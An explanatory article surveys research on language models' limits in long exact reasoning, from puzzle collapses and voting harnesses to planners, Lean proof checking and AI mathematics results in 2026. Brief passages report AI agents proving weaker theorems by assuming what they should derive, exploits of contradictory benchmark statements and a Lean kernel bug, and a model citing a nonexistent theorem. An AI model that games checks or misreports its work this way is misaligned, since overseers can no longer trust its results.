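*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used these two puzzles and two others. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. The paper mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without a reasoning trace, and DeepSeek's R1, which writes traces, with V3, which doesn't. Some tests also included OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size,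 and a simulator checked every move. A single illegal move failed the attempt, but the solution didn't have to be the shortest.

On small puzzles, the models without traces did as well as the others or better. On medium ones, traces helped. Beyond a certain size, every model's success rate fell to nearly zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, this began at seven or eight disks (127 or 255 moves). Failures occurred at 24 moves in Checkers Jumping and at 11 in River Crossing. The reasoning traces grew longer as the puzzles got harder, then shortened near the point of collapse, even though the models had plenty of tokens left.

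Shojaee and colleagues then put a solution method in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, but the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. Following a method should take much less work than finding one, so the researchers concluded that the models also had trouble carrying out steps.

This test is weaker than it sounds. The method for Checkers Jumping was a backtracking search, which tries every legal move and backs up from dead ends, so a model following it still had to do most of the work of finding a solution. The method for the Tower of Hanoi was a true step-by-step procedure, but it is so well known that the models had almost certainly seen it in training. Following it by hand also requires remembering which of many nested subproblems are unfinished.

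The suddenness of the collapse is also weak evidence of a missing ability, because a constant error rate can produce a similar drop. With 99% accuracy on each step, a model would solve the Tower of Hanoi 73% of the time with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and therefore roughly squares the success rate. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks, which predicts about 3% with nine, where its success rate did collapse. A constant error rate doesn't explain, however, why Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

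Utsho, Ameen and colleagues found similar collapses on nine puzzles, including sudoku and Rubik's Cube (*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, 2026). They tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which are about a year older than the frontier models of December 2026. They argue that a model truly following an algorithm would get worse gradually, so an abrupt drop suggests shallow pattern matching. But occasional slips in following an algorithm would also produce an abrupt drop, as their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi implies.

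### The replies

The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), came within days. It attributes the failures to the design of the experiments and credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

One objection was that the answers didn't fit within the models' output limits. At about ten tokens per move, twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen need 82,000, while Claude and DeepSeek had a limit of 64,000. This was a fair criticism of the largest puzzles, and Apple's revised paper leaves out everything above twelve disks. But eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens, so the limit can't explain the collapse. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that models cut long answers short before they reach the limit. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early would explain missing moves but not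 wrong ones, and with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50.

Two other experiments tested the effect of length more directly. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each prompt from the position it had reached. In ten attempts at each size, it still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse and often moved disks back and forth without making progress. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) let a model make single moves through a tool and see each result, but this didn't delay the collapse either.

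Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was right. With six or more pairs and a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution, yet Apple had counted these cases as failures. The revised paper drops them. On solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-person boat. This is easier than it sounds, because two pairs can repeatedly cross and send one pair back with the boat, finishing in 197 crossings. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences work.

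Shojaee and colleagues answer that the models they tested already failed on a solvable puzzle with three pairs. But that puzzle used a two-person boat, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with boats of that size, so the early failure seems to have been a weakness of the particular models Apple tested.

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They wrote one with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics and gives no exact success rate. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and compare the test to letting a student use software in an exam on integration. The programs show that the models knew the method, so they must have failed to play out the puzzle for some other reason. They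 don't show that the models can plan, because the models may have recalled a famous program.

Apple's finding about execution therefore holds up for the models of 2025. Without tools, they made mistakes in long exact sequences well before running out of room, even when they knew the method. There is less evidence about planning. The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of it because the plan is well known. River Crossing with four or five pairs is a better test, since the model has to search for one of a few workable sequences, but it was tried only ten times per version, with one model.

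### A fresh call for every move

If the trouble is execution, organizing the work differently may help even if the model stays the same. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a harness called MAKER that gives each move to a separate model call. For each move, it works as follows:

1. The harness sends the model the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move.
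2. The model writes the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The harness throws away any answer that is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens.
4. It repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
5. It uses the winning position as the starting point for the next move.

The strategy is easier to follow than Apple's recipe. If the previous move used the smallest disk, the model makes the only legal move with another disk. Otherwise it moves the smallest disk to the next peg, returning to the first after the third. To apply this rule, the model needs only the current position and the last move, and doesn't have to keep track of unfinished subproblems. That may be why MAKER succeeded in solving the puzzle by splitting it up, while Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, who also split it up but kept close to Apple's original prompts, had failed.

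Voting turns a fairly reliable step into an extremely reliable one. If a single answer is right with probability p, and only one wrong answer competes with it, then:

chance that the vote is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

If p is 99.9%, a model without voting has practically no chance of making 1,048,575 correct moves in a row. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even much longer tasks need few extra votes per move. Each move needs its own call, however, because if each call produced a long series of moves, two answers would seldom match exactly, and the expected cost would grow exponentially with the length of the series.

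Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't write long reasoning traces, and accepted each move once it was three votes ahead. MAKER solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without an error. It needed at least three model calls per move, or more than three million in total.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, and this was nearly true. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 positions, no position produced an error both times. On the full puzzle, though, the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious answers reduced these double errors. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

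This is strong evidence that a model doesn't need to be especially capable to carry out a very long procedure. It doesn't show whether the model could have found the procedure, because people supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how many important tasks can be broken down so finely.

### Steps that voting can't fix

Pushkin and Abbé tried single-step calls with voting on Checkers Jumping and found that a few hard steps could make this method fail. They also supplied the strategy, and o4-mini had more trouble writing down the new position than choosing the move. It tended to leave a checker out of a long block of red ones, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Copying positions is probably easier in the Tower of Hanoi because every disk has its own number. The researchers suggest numbering the checkers too,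 but they didn't test this.

Voting only helps if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gets a step right 40% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 60%, requiring a lead of three votes produces the right answer only 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of ten reduces that to less than 2%. If the wrong answer wins, MAKER passes the wrong position to the next call, which has no record of earlier positions and can't detect the mistake.

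Their alternative, LEAD, lets the model look a short way ahead when a step appears difficult:

1. The harness asks for the next move several times, usually n times for a puzzle of size n. If all the answers agree, it accepts the move.
2. If they disagree, it asks the model to write out eight moves from the current position, and another eight from the position before it.
3. It rejects any series from the earlier position that doesn't begin with the move already made, and asks again.
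4. It counts what each series gives for the current step as a vote, and continues until one answer is three votes ahead.

Starting earlier helps because a step can be hard when the model starts there but easy when it arrives from an earlier step. With n = 15, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right 50% of the time when it started from that position, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier.

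The table compares LEAD with single-step voting on Checkers Jumping, over 50 attempts in each case. Qwen is Qwen3-235B-Thinking.

| Model | n | Moves | Single-step voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
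| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen | 14 | 224 | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen | 15 | 255 | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen | 16 | 288 | 0% | 60% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 succeeded every time on puzzles with 224 moves, never with 255, and almost every time with 288, so length alone doesn't explain the results. Whether the model meets a position where it is consistently wrong depends on the size of the puzzle.

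LEAD can also miss errors, because it looks ahead only when the first answers disagree. For GPT-5.2 at n = 17 and Qwen at n = 16, the first answers were often unanimous and wrong, so Pushkin and Abbé increased the number of first answers to 70. With that many, a solution by GPT-5.2 at n = 17 used about 43.5 million tokens, or around 135,000 per move, compared with 2.1 million for single-step voting. The hard steps differed from model to model, so combining votes from several models might solve the problem with fewer tokens, though the researchers didn't try it.

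### Calculating a hash in 196 calls

With both remedies, the model doesn't have to remember anything from one step to the next. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, instead had a model keep track of a long calculation within one growing conversation. The task was to compute an MD5 hash, a 32-character fingerprint of a text. A model can't guess the hash from the text, because a tiny change in the text produces a completely different hash.

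The calculation keeps four numbers, a, b, c and d, and updates them in 64 rounds:

new b = b + rotate(a + f(b, c, d) + K + M)

(a, b, c, d) ← (d, new b, b, c)

Here f is a fixed function, K is a constant for the round, M is a piece of the text, and "rotate" shifts the binary digits in a circle. In the main test, software tools did this arithmetic exactly. The model had to call the tools in the right order, copy the four numbers from one call to the next, and swap them around after every round. A single copying mistake would make the hash wrong. The full calculation took 196 calls, with three per round, two at the start and two at the end.

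Through one hosting company, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, completed 34 runs and got the correct hash in 21 of them, or 62%. Another 71 runs ended without a hash because the model got stuck in a loop, the model stopped early, or the researchers aborted the run. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate to 20%. That is probably too low, since some were development runs, but 62% is too high because stopping early is a common way to fail at a long task. If errors were spread evenly, the two rates would imply an accuracy of between 99.2% and 99.8% per step.

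Pai and Xian report that success depended above all on keeping the model's reasoning trace in the context window between calls. Without the trace, the model usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. Moving the same text from the trace into the model's visible replies didn't help. The model presumably learned in training to use the trace as working notes, and may treat identical text elsewhere as finished output.

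In the running-sum test, by contrast, models did well even though the software deleted their earlier traces. The latest total was still visible in the rest of the conversation. After a round of MD5, however, the tool returns one new number, and the trace may be the only place where the model recorded which number now plays which role. Mixing up these roles was the most common new mistake in the failed runs.

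These findings are tentative. Pai and Xian give no success counts for the runs with and without the trace, tested only one model, and describe their results table as provisional. The same model, run through a second hosting company, completed only two runs, both wrong, and produced no hash in 71 others. The way a company runs a model can evidently matter as much as the model itself. The researchers also replaced the exact tools with further calls to the same model and took a majority vote of three answers for each operation. They say this produced correct hashes too, but don't report how often.

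Some of the mistakes were systematic, like those at the hard steps in Checkers Jumping. In seven long runs, the model jumped from round 39 to round 48, and none of those runs produced the correct hash. Voting on the arithmetic can't fix this, because the skipped rounds leave no arithmetic to vote on.

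## Using programs and proof checkers for exact steps

The models that made mistakes while solving the Tower of Hanoi could write a short program that solves it. A model that uses other software for exact steps must still describe the problem correctly, but it doesn't have to carry out the steps itself. The software may also report errors in the description.

### Writing a program instead of calculating

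*Agentic Large Language Models* traces this approach to early systems that wrote their reasoning as Python and let a computer run it. In 2023, one of them, program-aided language, solved 72% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems and outperformed much larger models of the time (*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)).

Writing a program might help a model because code is more precise than prose, or because a computer runs it without mistakes. To separate these explanations, *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,113 problems from 40 kinds of task, including arithmetic, sorting and finding routes through networks.

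| How the model worked | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Reasoned in prose | 17.2% |
| Wrote a program and worked out its result in text | 17.4% |
| Wrote the same program and let Python run it | 48.8% |

Accuracy nearly tripled when six models wrote code and a computer ran it, but writing code without running it made no measurable difference. The models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, were small or old, so frontier models with long reasoning traces would probably gain less. About half the answers were still wrong when Python ran the program, and nearly all of those errors must come from the programs, since Python executes them as written.

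Code helps less when a problem has few steps. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compared code with written derivations on 436 problems and found that code improved accuracy only modestly, although three hard problems needed written derivations too long for the output limit. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) trained copies of one small model to answer in prose, Python or Lean. As the number of operations rose, the copies that wrote programs stayed much more accurate than the one that wrote prose.

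Accuracy also depends on how much of the procedure the program handles. In the MD5 experiment, tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to call them in order and sometimes skipped whole rounds. A program for the entire calculation would have avoided that.

### Sending a problem to a planner

For some problems the model doesn't need to know a method at all. A planner is a program that searches for a series of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Suppose a van has to take a parcel from a depot to a shop, and the only route goes through a market. The model translates this into PDDL, the standard language for planners. In slightly simplified form, it might write:

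```
(:objects van parcel depot market shop)
(:init (at van depot) (at parcel depot)
       (road depot market))
(:goal (at parcel shop))
```

A separate file contains the rules, for example that the van can drive only where there is a road. The planner finds no plan, because the model left out the road from the market to the shop. The harness sends this result back to the model, which adds `(road market shop)`. The planner then returns a plan to load the parcel, drive to the market, drive to the shop and unload. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes this kind of repair in up to five rounds.

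The planner detected the missing road only because the task was impossible without it. If the model had instead added a nonexistent direct road from the depot to the shop, the planner would have found a shorter plan and returned no error to the model.

Translation works well when the description states every fact. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the same models on planning directly and on translating the problem for a planner. With 30 blocks to rearrange, Gemini 3 Flash planned correctly at most 20% of the time, but its translations were perfect up to 100 blocks. A perfect translation doesn't guarantee a plan, however. The planner ran out of time on the larger translations, so the researchers compared those with a reference file instead.

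A short description can also require a huge file. In an example from Jiang, Huang and colleagues, one sentence describes 10,000 blocks and puts every even-numbered block in a single stack. Writing that out takes tens of thousands of lines of PDDL, and models often made mistakes when they wrote such files directly. They did better when they wrote a short Python program to generate the file.

In weaker set-ups, translation errors can outweigh the benefit of using a planner. In one comparison in *PDDLCoder* (2026), 49% of the files from a method without an outside syntax check contained syntax errors. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, planning directly beat every translation method except PDDLCoder, which checks its files as it writes them. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) reports that models asked only to translate a problem can still use tokens solving it instead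 of leaving the search to the planner.

### PlanBench and outside verifiers

*PlanBench* (2022) tests whether models can plan. Its best-known tasks, Blocksworld, involve rearranging three to five blocks in up to 16 steps. A "Mystery" version keeps the logic but replaces words such as "pick up" with unrelated ones, so a model can't rely on what it has read about stacking things. GPT-4 failed most of the original tasks. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), o1-preview solved 97.8% of the original Blocksworld tasks and 52.8% of the Mystery ones.

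The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group built PlanBench, concluded that language models can't plan but can help a system that does. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposes that the model suggest a plan and outside verifiers check it. Their objections go back to the model, which tries again until every verifier accepts. A plan that passes is correct under the verifiers' rules even if the model is a poor planner, but the loop may never find one. The verifier has to be a separate program because models that critique their own plans can end up with worse ones, according to research summarized in *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026).

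*Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a loop on PlanBench, with up to five rounds of corrections.

| Model | Blocksworld, alone | Blocksworld, with verifier | Mystery, alone | Mystery, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 69.5% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 54.8% | 83.5% | 0% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.1% | 100% | 43.3% | 65.5% |

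The verifier helped every model, but it couldn't make up for an ability that a model almost entirely lacked. Even DeepSeek-R1 gained less on Mystery than it would have from five independent attempts, which at 43.3% each would produce at least one valid plan 94% of the time. The model evidently kept failing the same tasks, even after the verifier pointed out its errors.

Newer models do better on Mystery without help. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues report 82.0% for GLM-5 and 60.5% for Claude 4.6, compared with 87.3% for a small Llama model that translated each task for a planner. They report only 6.2% for GPT-5.2, far below o1-preview's score two years earlier, so the settings probably lowered its score.

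The strongest evidence against Kambhampati's conclusion comes from harder tasks. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems, some with hundreds of blocks. In the latest version of the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 without tools, while the best of three conventional planners solved 234 within half an hour each. With all names replaced by random strings, Gemini solved 231.

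Stanford HAI's 2026 report shows earlier results from this study under the heading "PlanBench", although the tasks are not from PlanBench. In those results, GPT-5 solves 205 of the 360 problems, and LAMA, an older planner, solves 204. GPT-5 solves 152 when the names are scrambled. None of the models in that comparison used outside tools.

Frontier models can plan, but not reliably. Corrêa and colleagues used a verifier to find out which plans were valid, and a company sending out real vans on a model's plans would need one too. Conventional planners also typically solve these problems within seconds on a single processor core, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

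### How Lean checks a proof

A proof checker does for mathematics what a plan verifier does for plans. In Lean, the most popular checker among mathematicians, this short theorem says that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (a b m n : Nat)
    (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement that if a is twice m and b is twice n, then a + b is twice m + n. The last line proves it by replacing a with 2m and b with 2n, then multiplying out the right-hand side, which makes both sides 2m + 2n.

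Lean expands that last line into a much longer expression that contains every inference, and passes it to the kernel, a small program that applies only the basic rules of the logic. The kernel works out what each part of the expression proves and compares it with what is needed at that point. For example, a proof of b = 2n doesn't fit where the argument requires a = 2m. The kernel rejects the whole proof if it finds a single mismatch. If the statement had ended in `2 * (m + n) + 1`, no proof would pass, and Lean would show the model which equation remained unproved.

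With a proof checker, nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote a proof. This matters because models now write proofs too long for anyone to read. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on packing spheres, took people about 20 years of combined work. In 2026, Anthropic's models wrote 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

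If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the file and its libraries. But someone could carelessly or dishonestly add an axiom that assumes the result, so the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends listing the axioms behind a theorem. For AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed, it describes a stricter procedure, in which a separate tool compares the proved statement with a trusted copy and a second, independently written kernel can repeat the check.

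The kernel can also have faults. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, that exploited a bug in the kernel. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of the bug report, according to the account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The second kernel did not have this bug, but The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes that Kumar found a way to exploit a different one in it at the same time.

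### When the statement is wrong

Kernel bugs are rare, and mistakes in the statement are a much more common problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement but would never accept a proof of it, so this kind of mistake is usually noticed. A translation that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous because a model can prove it.

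*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) documents such a case in CombiBench, a set of test problems. The original problem concerned the smallest period of a sequence, the shortest shift that leaves it unchanged. The Lean version required that no smaller number be a period but did not exclude zero. Shifting a sequence by zero places always leaves it unchanged, so the assumptions contradicted each other. Anything can be proved from contradictory assumptions, so a model could "solve" the problem without doing any of the intended mathematics.

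The audit covered about 10,000 problems, many of them copies of one another, and software raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of which were confirmed as definite faults, such as false statements or contradictory assumptions. Deciding whether the remaining translations match their originals takes judgement, and experts can get it wrong. For example, the audit criticizes one Lean exercise for omitting the condition that a vector space has finitely many dimensions, which it calls essential. But the result also holds in infinitely many dimensions, given the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's standard axioms.

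Models also change statements while working on a proof. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) reports that its agents sometimes produced valid proofs of weaker theorems, for instance by assuming something they were supposed to derive. A Lean file may also prove something other than the paper's main theorem. Buzzard estimates that the files for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code don't state that theorem, though OpenAI never said they did.

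In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) go further and argue that no algorithm can reliably resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose. They also find that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't match the written proof, which is a good reason not to treat the written argument as checked. The mismatch doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, as long as the Lean statement is right. Their result about algorithms concerns the worst possible texts, and mathematicians can usually settle an ambiguity in a particular statement by reading it carefully or asking its author.

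### Work that no program can fully check

A program can do the calculations in a long contract exactly, such as a late fee of 2% a month. But someone first has to decide whether a delivery was late "through no fault of the supplier", and no program can verify that decision. A model that reads each clause correctly 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of reading 60 clauses without a mistake, and exact arithmetic afterwards doesn't improve that chance.

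Reconciling records is a little easier to check. A program can confirm that the payments in a bank statement add up to the invoices marked as paid. But if two customers each owe €500 and the model credits a payment to the wrong one, the totals still match. Passing such a check is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than a proof that Lean accepts.

Leading models scored 60% to 90% on tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning in early 2026, according to Stanford HAI's report. Newer models probably score higher, but these tests don't show how often a model would get a whole contract right.

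Using a second language model as the checker is risky when a task has no sound verifier. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) warns that people are most likely to overrate a model's criticism in these tasks, because no verifier exposes its mistakes. A more modest safeguard is to have the first model cite the clause or record behind every decision, so that a person can check a sample.

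### Whether tools remove the limit

The case for saying that tools have removed the limit is strong where the task is easy to state. Nobody thinks an accountant is bad at arithmetic for using a spreadsheet, and the same could be said of a model that runs a program. The opposing view is that the difficulty has moved to translating the task and supervising the result. A simple calculation shows what each side gets right:

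without tools: chance of success = t × pᴴ

with tools: chance of success = t

Here t is the chance that the model has understood the task and stated it correctly, p is its accuracy per step, and H is the number of steps. With 99.99% accuracy and 10,000 steps, pᴴ is about 37%, so a tool nearly triples the chance of success. It does nothing for t. (The formula treats t as equal in both cases, which is generous to tools, since a program has to be more exact than an informal understanding.)

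Moving the difficulty to translation still helps, because a translation is usually far shorter than the work it replaces. A program for the Tower of Hanoi is about as long for twenty disks as for three, and someone can test it on three. A model adding figures by itself makes occasional mistakes, while a program that handles refunds wrongly does so every time. This consistency can cause more damage, but it also makes the error easier to find and fix.

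The effort of supervision depends on how much someone has to read to know what the computer was asked to do. Fermat's Last Theorem takes only a line or two to state, however long the proof. The statement in a recent Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central result in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked carefully that the most intricate of these definitions were correct.

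## Comparison with top experts on problems that can be checked

Mathematics is probably the fairest field for comparing AI with leading experts, because a proof is right or wrong whoever wrote it, and a proof checker such as Lean can often determine which. People still disagree about whether AI has surpassed the best mathematicians, partly because they mean different things by "surpassed".

### Three meanings of surpassing experts

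The least demanding meaning of "outperforming experts" is that a model does better than a typical specialist. Testing this requires a sample of specialists to attempt the same problems as the model under the same conditions.

A model could also beat the best specialist on problems whose answers somebody already knows. The most suitable problems are ones an expert has solved without yet publishing the solution, because a model's training data may include published solutions.

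The most demanding sense of surpassing top experts is solving problems that their whole field has tried and failed to solve. A list of open problems is the natural test.

The same model can look worse than people on a test of unpublished problems and better on a test of open problems because of how the problems are chosen. Someone has already solved every unpublished problem in such a test, so people as a group score 100%. They score zero on open problems because nobody has solved them.

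### Famous problems solved in late 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water flows:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity, and f is any outside force, such as stirring. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down (called blowup), for instance by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem in a run that took 88 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI's Navier-Stokes math breakthrough sparks dispute over who gets credit* (2026). If every agent ran the whole time, that is about 100 years of work by a single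 agent.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes how OpenAI arrived at its Navier-Stokes proof. He had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about their unpublished work. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that the two developed the method partly with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and say this may have influenced the model's output. OpenAI denies seeing the work and, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), says Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed an open letter accusing AI companies of putting speed ahead of verification and attribution.

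The proof is valid either way, but the dispute affects what it shows about AI. If Buckmaster is right, the agents may have completed an approach that people had already found, rather than finding it themselves, as OpenAI says. Outsiders probably can't settle this without OpenAI's internal records.

On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with a lot of help from AI, that blowup can happen with no outside force. This result is stronger, because zero is a smooth force. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Both proofs have computer-checkable versions, as the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that month.

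Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, ζ(s) equals zero only where the real part of s is 1/2. The positions of these zeros limit the error in a standard estimate of the number of primes below x. In October, an OpenAI model had proved that no zeros have a real part above 7/8, which limits the error to roughly x to the power 7/8. The full hypothesis reduces that limit to roughly the square root of x. For primes below 10²⁴, the limit falls from about 10²¹ to about 10¹², ignoring smaller factors.

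Alpöge worked with Anthropic's Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he says he started with an easier setting, then steered the work toward another where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a key suggestion near the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers.

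Nobody has yet written a version of the proof that people can read. Alpöge's attempt passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. So mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but can't yet learn much from the proof about why.

An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated December 4. The conjecture said that any smooth space with the same overall shape as the four-dimensional sphere also matches it smoothly, without creases. The model constructed "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary one continuously but not smoothly. The proof checker Lean accepted the proof that one such sphere exists. The papers also contain broader results, including that infinitely many exotic spheres exist (GeekRadar's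 *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026)).

The model gave two proofs. One follows a research program that Morrison helped develop as a research mathematician, according to *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026). That proof has no Lean version yet. Lean accepted the other proof, which instead uses objects called monopoles.

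These results count as surpassing experts in the most demanding sense, since the whole field had failed to solve each problem. But the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the November proof about fluids came from leading mathematicians working with AI, so they don't show what the AI would have achieved alone.

### First Proof's unpublished problems

A group of mathematicians started the First Proof project to test AI on questions from their own research. They had solved these questions but not yet put the answers online. In the first round, in February 2026, anyone could take part and nobody graded the answers formally. OpenAI said that for some problems, people had chosen the best of a few attempts to submit.

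The June round was much stricter. As Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof Second Batch*, the organizers ran every system themselves. Each system had one attempt at ten problems, with 24 hours and no human help. Thirty expert referees graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them, and at least two read each proof. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions that the referee would trust a knowledgeable mathematician to make without a second check.

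Four systems took part in June and five in October, when the test used ten new problems.

| System | Passed in June | Cost | Correct in October | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, an academic harness | 6 | $3,186 | 9 | $1,888 |
| OpenAI's model alone (GPT-5.5 Pro, then GPT-6 Astra) | 5 | $117 | 7 | $36 |
| UCLA Moonshot, an academic harness | 5 | $4,799 | – | – |
| Momus, an academic harness | 1 | $1,014 | – | – |
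| MerLean, an academic harness | – | – | 4 | |
| Siege, Anthropic's harness for Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 3 | |
| Humanize, based on the open-weight Kimi K3 | – | – | 0 | about $2,000 |

In June, seven of the ten problems were each passed by at least one system. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this is not a score of 70% for any single system. ProofCouncil might have passed a seventh problem, but errors on OpenAI's servers kept it from submitting an answer.

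The referees noticed that the systems often proved routine steps in great detail and skipped over the hardest ones. On a geometry problem, GPT-5.5 Pro cited a theorem from an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth. The theorem was almost exactly what the model had to prove, but the paper contains no such result. On another problem, three systems passed by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem, and two of them didn't cite his proof.

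At its best, though, ProofCouncil did original work. It solved a problem about equations with random noise by a different method from the authors' and proved a somewhat stronger result. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless.

Problems that took people longer were not always harder for AI:

| June problem | Time the people took | Systems that passed |
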